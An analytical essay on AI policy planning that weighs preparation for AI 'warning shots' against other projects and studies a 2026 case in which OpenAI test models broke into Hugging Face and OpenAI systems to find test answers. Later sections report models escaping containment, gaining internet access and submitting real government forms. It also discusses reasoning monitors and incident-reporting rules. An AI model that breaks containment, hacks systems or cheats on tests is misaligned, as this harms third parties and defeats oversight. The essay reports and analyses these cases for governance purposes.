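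Planners make a similar mistake if they value a podcast as though it were certain to change a whole field's culture. Matheson and Matheson (2005), in *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations*, rate the quality of imperfect interventions from 0 to 1. They warn that a somewhat imperfect intervention can be worth little even when a perfect one would be very valuable. A wall around a whole town might save millions, for example, but almost nothing if it has one gap.

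An intervention can also have side effects. Shachter and Heckerman mention the monkey's paw story, in which a man wishes for wealth and gets it through the death of his son. They also distinguish causing a result from learning that it has happened. Someone who could choose to pay no income tax would be richer, but someone who learns that they will pay none has probably lost their job. Likewise, if thousands of machine-learning researchers start listening to a podcast about catastrophe, this is partly a sign that they were already worried. A team that gets the same number of downloads by advertising shouldn't expect the same change in researchers' conversations.

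Control can also destroy information. The textbook section *The Value of Information and Control* gives the example of someone deciding whether to report a fire. If they could control the smoke without seeing whether there was a fire, their expected result would fall from −22.6 to −23.2, because smoke would no longer be evidence of a fire. An AI company would lose a warning in the same way if it trained its systems to stop making small, visible mistakes without fixing the cause.

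If the person who receives information also makes the decision, the information by itself can't worsen their expected result, because they can ignore it. von Winterfeldt, Kavet and colleagues (2012) point out in *The Value of Environmental Information without Control of Subsequent Decisions* that this is guaranteed only when the same person or agency does both. A policy group that briefs a minister has no such guarantee, because the minister might read that AI is becoming dangerously powerful and decide that the country needs more of it.

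### Prepared proposals and brief openings

The best-known account of how much control people gain over a political response by being ready comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who studied the US federal government in the 1980s. He argued that problems attract officials' attention, experts develop solutions, and the political mood changes, all largely independently of one another, and that major change needs all three to come together during a brief "policy window".

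Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, explains why a solution usually has to exist before an opportunity to adopt it arises. Officials' attention moves quickly from one issue to the next, but a major proposal can take years or decades to become acceptable to the people who must support it. Kingdon wrote that when a window opens, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch".

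*The Pre-Positioning Problem*, an essay on AI advocacy, gives three American examples. The 2008 bank rescue passed within days, largely on the basis of a three-page proposal the Treasury had drafted months earlier. After the attacks of 11 September, surveillance proposals that had lacked political support became the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks. A commission published more than 80 cybersecurity recommendations nine months before the public learned of the SolarWinds hack in 2020, and a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents drew heavily on those recommendations.

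These cases show that governments do use proposals they already have. They are weaker evidence that five outsiders could write one, because all three proposals came through relationships inside government, as the essay acknowledges. The essay also includes only cases in which a prepared proposal succeeded. Estimating how much preparation helps would require counting the drafts that nobody used after a crisis and the crises in which officials improvised a good response.

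Disasters also open policy windows less reliably than these examples suggest. Political scientists call an event that suddenly draws attention to a problem a focusing event. In *After Disaster*, Birkland studied the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He prefers the term "potential focusing event" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention a disaster will get. He defines it as a sudden, fairly rare event that harms a particular place or community, or reveals possible harm to one, and that officials and the public learn of at almost the same time.

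Many such events don't change what governments work on, according to the research review in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021). The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill did end a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings get a lot of attention but don't often change policy, partly because the opposing sides flood the debate with their own explanations. Windows for policy change usually open after people have experienced a problem repeatedly, rather than after a single event. A group that uses its whole reserve on the first AI disaster may therefore have nothing left when a later one makes policy change possible.

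*From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) lists conditions that affect whether an event changes the agenda, including clear causes, existing public interest, and organised groups that are ready to mobilise. Birkland's model of attention, which includes how many people speak up about an issue, fits earthquakes better than hurricanes. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare attribute this to the greater amount of politics around earthquakes. This gives some support for preparing before an event, since planners can help organise a group. But groups also tend to form around issues that people already care about, so the pattern doesn't show how much organising adds.

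Good evidence supports the premise that responses to warning shots are hard to steer. After 11 September, the US government moved FEMA into the new Department of Homeland Security and shifted the agency's focus from natural disasters to terrorism. Birkland argues that this badly weakened the country's ability to deal with natural disasters, and that the attacks gave little reason for the change because the emergency services had responded reasonably well. *Against Wake-Up Calls* gives the older example of the Maginot Line, fortifications that France finished in 1938 to stop an attack like those of the First World War, and that German forces went around in 1940.

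A government may also respond to the damage without addressing its cause. DeLeo and colleagues examined eleven laws on COVID-19 that the US Congress passed between March and August 2020. The laws paid for relief, testing and treatment, or loosened the rules of existing programmes, but none tried to prevent another pandemic. They wrote during the pandemic, so later laws may have done more. A similar response to harm from AI would compensate victims and repair damaged systems without changing how companies build the next model.

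This evidence is a poor basis for estimating how much having a draft ready raises the chance of a good response to an AI disaster. Cairney complains that most of the hundreds of studies that use Kingdon's ideas do so superficially, and Signé notes a dispute over whether those ideas can be tested or only help to describe events. No study measures that effect, so a planner has to guess.

### Podcasts can fail too

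Defenders of preparation have a second objection, which is that a team can choose to start a podcast but has no control over whether anyone listens. If it broke the podcast's success into steps, as the forecaster did for warning shots, it might give a 50% chance that the podcast is excellent, 20% that machine-learning researchers take it up, and 20% that AI companies then behave differently. Multiplying these invented figures gives a 2% chance of success. Anyone who dismisses preparation because it depends on an unlikely event should worry about the podcast for the same reason.

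The best argument for the podcast is that the team can quickly find out how it is doing and try again. After three months the team will know who is listening, and it can change the format or give up. Ten independent attempts with a 2% chance each would have about an 18% chance of at least one success. The attempts wouldn't be independent, because researchers might dislike every podcast about catastrophe, but a few failures would reveal that. Preparing for a disaster gives less feedback. A group can run exercises and ask officials whether they would use a draft, but nobody can find out how a minister behaves in an AI emergency until one happens.

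People may also prefer familiar work because it feels manageable. In experiments, people often give up some money to keep control of a decision. A team of writers may convince itself that another article is the best use of April because it knows how to write articles and has no idea how to approach a ministry.

Familiarity can be a good reason for choosing a project, though. People who have made podcasts know how long one takes, and they will probably be better at making another than at getting a law passed. The preference is a bias only if it remains after the team has accounted for these advantages. The team can check by writing out the steps and probabilities for both projects in the same form, then asking someone with no stake in either to criticise them. It can also ask whether it would pay strangers to do the familiar project. Crisis planning can appeal to people for bad reasons too,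 such as the chance to imagine themselves advising the prime minister.

### Comparing the next four months of work

Preparing for an event and trying to cause a change both depend on things the planner doesn't control, so the planner can value them in the same way. Preparation is worth the probability of the event multiplied by how much the preparation improves the response. Work to cause a change is worth its chance of success multiplied by its effect. The planner should compare what the next few months of each would add, not the overall importance of the two causes. Even if warning shots matter more than podcasts, an eleventh draft law prepared for a warning shot may add nothing to the existing ten.

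Suppose a team has four months. It could raise the chance that people working on AI risk have a good plan from 50% to 60%, in the forecaster's four-step chain that gave 0.66%. Or it could make the podcast, which has a 2% chance of adding one percentage point to the chance of a good future and is therefore worth 0.02 points. If p is the probability of a warning shot, the preparation is worth

p × 0.10 × 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.00175p, or 0.175p percentage points.

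This comes to about 0.13 points if p is 75% and 0.02 points if p is 12%. The break-even probability is 0.02/0.175, or about 11%.

At Bensinger's 12%, the two projects are almost equal, so the team would lose very little by picking the wrong one. At 75%, it would lose 0.11 points by making the podcast. A team that takes both estimates seriously and accepts the other estimates in the chain should therefore prepare. But if a good plan has a 0.5% chance of changing the outcome, rather than the forecaster's 5%, preparing is worth less than 0.02 points even if a warning shot is certain. In that case, the team should make the podcast.

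The chain also leaves out any harm that preparation prevents. Suppose the chance of a warning shot is 12%, and that a panicky reaction would remove all chance of a good future. If preparation makes this reaction one percentage point less likely, someone who puts the chance of a good future at 30% should value that at 0.12 × 0.01 × 30, or 0.036 percentage points, which is more than the podcast is worth. For someone who puts it at 1%, like Bensinger in the imagined case, the value is only 0.0012 points, so optimists about AI have much more reason than pessimists to prepare for a bad reaction.

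So far the team has had to choose one project for the whole four months. Most work has diminishing returns, so each extra month adds less than the one before. A team writes the most obviously missing proposal first and interviews its best podcast guests first. In the table, the four months of preparation raise the chance of a good plan by 4, 3, 2 and 1 percentage points. The value added by each month of podcast work falls at the same rate.

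| Month spent on a project | Preparing, if p is 12% | Preparing, if p is 75% | Podcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0084 | 0.053 | 0.008 |
| Second | 0.0063 | 0.039 | 0.006 |
| Third | 0.0042 | 0.026 | 0.004 |
| Fourth | 0.0021 | 0.013 | 0.002 |

The team should give each month to whichever project would gain more from it. If p is 12%, this means spending two months on each, which gives about 0.029 points, compared with about 0.02 for four months on either project alone. If p is 75%, even the fourth month of preparation adds more than the first month of the podcast, so the team should spend all four months preparing.

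With these figures, a mixture is best if p is between about 3% and 46%. When the team had to choose one project, the best choice switched from one to the other at 11%. Diminishing returns usually favour a mixture, and they also make the decision less sensitive to a bad estimate, because a small error in p shifts a month or less of the team's time.

Some projects have increasing returns, at least at first. A minister cannot use half a draft law, and a podcast may need twenty episodes before anyone recommends it. A very small team may therefore do better finishing one project than starting two. Different groups can then specialise and still produce a mix of projects between them, provided they know what the others are doing.

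### Work that is useful with or without a crisis

The team may be able to do both kinds of work at once. Suppose it drafts a law that a government could pass in an ordinary year and also use in an emergency. Because the draft is less suited to an emergency, it raises the chance of a good plan by 8 percentage points instead of 10. But it also has a 1% chance of adding one point to the chance of a good future through ordinary legislation before any crisis. The draft is worth 0.01 + 0.14p points.

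| Four months spent on | If p is 0 | If p is 12% | If p is 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan for emergencies only | 0 | 0.021 | 0.131 |
| The podcast | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| A draft for either situation | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.115 |

The draft for either situation is the best of the three if p is between about 7% and 29%, and it loses little outside that range. It is worth 0.01 points less than the podcast if no warning shot can happen, and 0.016 points less than the emergency plan if p is 75%. The branching plan did better than a simple division of time because it included this sort of work.

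Such work is easier to find because disasters aren't the only events that open policy windows. Cairney cites a study of Canadian politics in which elections opened them most often. Elections happen every few years, so a group can plan its drafting around the manifestos. Cairney also describes cases in which one person had far more influence over a city or a school system than Kingdon thought possible in Washington. A small group might therefore get a rule adopted locally first, which would give a national government something to copy in an emergency. In the cybersecurity example, the government carried out about 80% of the commission's recommendations over five years, so the list was useful well beyond the law on reporting incidents.

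*The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* treats explaining the dangers of AI to the public as necessary for a disaster to work as a warning. Explaining them is also useful in years without a disaster. But public attention doesn't always influence politicians. Signé describes research by Schiff (2024), who found that discussion of AI on social media influenced what Congress paid attention to when people talked about the economy, but not when they talked about ethics.

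Almost any document could in theory help in a crisis, so it is easy to claim that a piece of work is useful whether or not a disaster happens. To test the claim, the team can show an official the draft and ask whether they would use it this year, then what they would need to add the day after a disaster. If the official would use it only after a disaster, the team should multiply the draft's whole value by p.

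## Revising estimates and plans after an incident

The value of emergency preparation depends on the probability of a warning shot. A planner who wrote that probability down in January will have to look at it again if an AI system does something alarming in July. They can work through four steps:

1. Check whether the event meets the definition they fixed beforehand.
2. Ask how much likelier the event was on one view of the future than on another, and adjust the estimate accordingly.
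3. Judge the event's effects separately from the fact that it happened.
4. See whether the event passed a signpost or moved an estimate across a break-even value, and change the plan only if it did.

An alarming event makes people want to act, so they are tempted to choose a plan first and then stretch the definition to justify it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test of their hacking ability. The models had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products. They exchanged information through unapproved channels and also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI found that they were mainly trying to cheat by looking for the answers to the test. They obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, and nobody died.

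Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and suspected an AI agent. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company disclosed its involvement two days later. One of its teams had noticed similar behaviour in late May, but the staff who dealt with security incidents in early July didn't realise how significant it was.

Many people, including OpenAI, called the break-in a warning shot. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) quotes Peter Wallich, formerly of the UK government's AI Security Institute, as saying that people had often dismissed such warnings as science fiction. The break-in fits the broad definition of a warning shot, but it falls far short of Bensinger's threshold and of the 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in the expert panel's forecast.

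The event Bensinger gave a 12% chance has therefore not happened yet, and the break-in doesn't refute the estimate. But the break-in, though a smaller event, can still be evidence about how likely the larger one is.

### Updating by likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio is the probability of some evidence on one view, divided by its probability on another. To update, a planner multiplies the odds they gave the two views beforehand by this ratio:

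new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a planner shares Bensinger's 12% estimate for a large warning shot because they are unsure which of two views is right. On the "leaky" view, companies keep losing control of AI systems in public, and the chance of a large warning shot is 30%. On the "quiet" view, public failures are rare, and the chance is 5%. The planner gives the leaky view a 28% chance of being right, so the overall chance of a large warning shot is 0.28 × 30% + 0.72 × 5% = 12%. All these figures except the 12% are invented.

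Suppose also that a break-in like July's had a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2026 on the leaky view and a 20% chance on the quiet view. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds in favour of the leaky view go from 28:72 to 84:72, and the probability of that view rises from 28% to about 54%. The chance of a large warning shot becomes 0.54 × 30% + 0.46 × 5%, or about 18.5%.

The size of the change depends on the ratio of the break-in's probabilities under the two views, not on how shocking the event was. If the planner had thought a break-in equally likely under both, the ratio would be 1 and the estimate would stay at 12%.

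The same event can also have different likelihood ratios for different questions. Some early writers on AI safety expected a highly capable system to hide its intentions until it could take over. The July models broke in to get test answers, and they would probably have done much the same whether or not later systems turn out to hide their aims. The ratio for that question is therefore close to 1, so the break-in isn't strong evidence for either side.

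People also disagree about whether the cause was powerful models or careless engineering. Klonick quotes the security specialist Dan Guido, who called the incident "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Some of OpenAI's findings support his view. When the company repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but wasn't running it on these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. Both findings are more likely if ordinary precautions work and the company didn't use them. They are weaker evidence about models that can also get past ordinary precautions.

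### Later disclosures are not independent evidence

Ortutay's *A timeline of developments in AI safety* lists what other companies and governments then disclosed. On 30 July, Anthropic said its models had hacked three organisations during tests. Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked a company, and Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had hacked three. On 24 September, Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a government portal for health statistics.

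A planner who multiplied the odds by 3 for July and for each of these four disclosures would multiply them by 243 in total and become 99% sure of the leaky view. That would be a mistake because the disclosures are closely connected. A testing start-up called Irregular ran the tests in which the Meta and Google models broke out, and it said that Meta's episode involved a fault Anthropic had already disclosed. Google's incidents in May and the Australian one in June happened before the Hugging Face break-in, but the public didn't know about them at the time of the break-in.

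Companies also search harder after an embarrassing discovery. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. After the July disclosure, a search that large had a good chance of finding something whichever of the two views was right, so each later disclosure should change the odds by much less than a factor of 3.

### What companies and governments did next

*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it had paused training for two weeks on models intended for release, and that its largest planned run of one kind of training was still on hold. On 26 August, OpenAI published its full account of the break-in, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation. OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors on more of its training and testing. Staff who receive one of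 the most serious alerts are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. It announced this on 26 September, and two days later it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart of training on 24 October, while Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates it to 1 October, after an 11-day pause. Anthropic also paused some training, but Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) pointed out that neither company was stopping.

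The US government mostly asked for promises. In late September, six companies signed a White House agreement on internal controls and independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the result as continued self-regulation. On 9 October, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force told AI developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that the task force called this a national security obligation but named no penalties or means of enforcement.

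A week later, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. The practices cover monitoring, preserving evidence, shutting down unwanted activity, checking containment before a restart, and notifying the government. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent, without being told to, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's controls. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that such an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, and that the agencies define near misses separately. Forecasters could use these definitions to write clearer questions about small warning shots.

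In December, the six companies agreed to deadlines for their promises. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. There are also doubts about the government's own experts. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (PBS News, 2026) reported in November that the White House had asked staff at the federal centre for AI standards to report to it informally.

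Binding law has changed much less. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, found at the end of November that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such incidents. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will usually require reports within 72 hours. All three states define the incidents so narrowly that no known breakout has clearly qualified. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, although it is unclear whether it required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI did report it to the EU's AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation.

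### Arguments against tighter control

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, wanted fewer restrictions on the AI tools that defenders use. While his company was investigating the attack, American models kept blocking its requests because analysing an attack looks much like preparing one. The company turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own servers. Delangue argued that defenders need open models, which anyone can download and adapt. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, he also called for the release of the details of the hack and for $100 million of computing power for cyber defences.

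Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, told Kahn and Forlini that governments were more likely to restrict open models. They would then have to help defend the organisations that the restrictions had left less able to defend themselves. A planner who expected the break-in only to create support for "more safety" would have missed this dispute, in which both sides can say they want to prevent the next attack.

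Klonick objects that OpenAI described its own failure as a sign of how capable its models are, and that this encourages the wrong laws. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to report incidents and be able to shut their systems down. Klonick thinks a kill switch addresses an overpowerful machine, while the break-in revealed a company with poor containment and no outside oversight. Better remedies would be mandatory incident reports, independent audits, security standards for internal tests, and liability for harm to others. A bad law could last, because rules are hard to replace once companies have adapted to them, as with cookie notices on websites.

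The measures that followed in the autumn are closer to Klonick's list than to a kill switch. They involve reports and audits but lack the legal force Klonick wanted.

### Testing whether the break-in caused the changes

An event's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe how 2026 would have gone without the break-in, but a planner can check what was already under way and what else happened before each response.

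Much was already under way. Kahn and Forlini date the Trump administration's change in attitude to April, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a model whose hacking ability alarmed security officials and financial regulators. By early May, the White House was working with the leading companies on oversight, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026), presented by two federal officials on 14 May, set out plans for handling AI failures.

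On 2 June, President Trump issued an executive order to strengthen federal networks against AI-powered attacks and set up a process for evaluating models. The order invited companies to give the government access to new models 30 days before release, but barred its use to create mandatory licensing. Later that week, the government imposed temporary export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* already discussed whether one of those models would get Washington to act. The June order also led to a new White House group for sharing information about AI and cybersecurity, which Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

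The table gives a rough judgement of how much the break-in contributed to each response.

| Response | Other causes | Contribution of the July break-in |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause and new controls | The hacking ability of its next model, Astra | Large |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | Existing interest in Congress after Mythos | Probably affected the timing more than the content |
| Voluntary government testing, August | The June order | Probably small |
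| OpenAI's September pause | A new incident that month | Indirect |
| Disclosure demand, October | Incidents at Anthropic | Indirect |
| Voluntary federal practices, October | Work under way since at least May, and later incidents | Moderate |

Even OpenAI's August pause had more than one cause. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links it to the break-in, but according to *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, a Chinese news report by 杨, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it followed from a series of research observations rather than one decisive event.

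The more immediate cause of the October demand was Anthropic's disclosures, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. During tests in May and August, an Anthropic model that should have been filling in a practice form submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's real website. The department processed none of them.

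The break-in may still have mattered indirectly. If it prompted companies to search their records, it helped reveal the later incidents, which then prompted the government to act. In July, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of AI, doubted that the break-in would lead to regulation by itself but thought it would add to the alarm over Mythos. An indirect effect would also fit the research on disasters, which found that repeated experience of a problem creates opportunities for policy change more often than a single event does.

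### Forecasts that warning shots change little or do harm

Soares had predicted that warning shots wouldn't change much. Five months after the break-in, Congress has passed no law requiring incident reports, and the leading companies are still training new models, as Soares would expect. But people who think governments can respond well usually allow years for a major reform, so they wouldn't have expected a law by December either.

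Suppose an optimist about governments would have given a binding federal law a 20% chance of passing within five months, and a pessimist 2%. The optimist would then have given an 80% chance to no law passing, and the pessimist 98%. The absence of a law favours the pessimist's view by a likelihood ratio of 98/80, or about 1.2, which would move someone evenly divided between the two views from 50% to 55% confidence in the pessimist's. A law would have been much stronger evidence for the optimist's view, with a ratio of 10.

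Bensinger expected that a large warning shot would probably have no major effect, and that any major effect would probably be harmful. The July break-in is a poor test of these forecasts because it was much smaller than the event Bensinger had in mind. Bensinger's main fears were that the strictest rules would fall on the most careful developers and that governments would conclude they needed more AI. Neither has clearly followed from the break-in. The government did restrict Anthropic, which often warns about AI's dangers, but that was in June, before the break-in. Calls for powerful open models for defence come closest to the second harm, but governments haven't yet acted on them in any obvious way. The break-in gives these forecasts little support so far, though harm from a bad law could take years to appear.

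The new controls at OpenAI are better evidence of a helpful effect, since engineers now have to work differently. But the evidence is limited, because another of the company's models got onto the internet in September.

### Whether to change the plan

The five-person policy group in the earlier example chose as the signpost for its emergency branch a government agency blaming an AI system for deaths or for a power cut lasting more than a day. The break-in didn't meet that condition, so the group should not pull two people off their other work for four weeks. It could still use the attention the break-in drew in its ordinary work. On 15 October, the task force put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents, so a group with a draft on reporting had a good reason to send it to his office that week.

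After revising an estimate, a planner should compare it with the break-even values for the decisions they face. One team was considering an emergency package that would take six weeks to prepare and was worth the effort if the chance of a warning shot was above 15%. Its estimate has risen from 12% to 18.5%, so it should now prepare the package. Another group was choosing between ignoring warning shots and the branching plan. At 18.5% it should go on ignoring them, because the branching plan is the better choice only above 25%.

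The 18.5% rests on an invented likelihood ratio, so it helps to work out what ratio would change each decision. The estimate reaches 15% if the probability of the leaky view rises from 28% to 40%, which takes a ratio of about 1.7. It reaches 25% if that probability rises to 80%, which takes a ratio of about 10. The team with the package can discuss whether the break-in was at least 1.7 times as likely if the leaky view is right as if it is wrong, which is easier than agreeing on an exact figure. The group choosing between plans probably doesn't need that discussion, since few people would defend a ratio of 10.

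### Common mistakes after an event

People often widen a definition after the event. Someone who used Bensinger's threshold in June and counts the Hugging Face break-in as a warning shot in August has changed the question and can no longer compare the result with the 12%. Narrowing a definition is just as bad. A sceptic who said that no AI system would break into another company without instructions can't use faults in the test environment to dismiss the July case, unless the original forecast excluded cases with such faults.

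It is also easy to mistake announcements for effects. A company's promise to hire an auditor by 31 December is only an announcement until it leads to action, for example if the auditor finds a fault and the company delays a model to fix it. A planner can list promises with their dates and check in February which ones have changed what anyone does.

A single incident is weak evidence of how often such incidents happen. If events like the break-in happen independently at a steady average rate, seeing exactly one in a year is consistent, at the usual 95% level, with anything from one every forty years to more than five a year. Anthropic's review found three incidents in a larger sample of about 141,000 runs, or roughly one in 47,000. But its models were deliberately run without their normal cyber safeguards, so this figure doesn't show how often they would break out in ordinary use, and it is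 even weaker evidence of how often a breakout would kill people.

A group can also become so sure that a bigger event is coming that it drops its plan for a world without one. The illustrative update still leaves an 81.5% chance that no warning shot of Bensinger's size will ever happen. If the group stops training officials and spends all of next year on emergency briefings, it will probably have prepared for an event that never happens.
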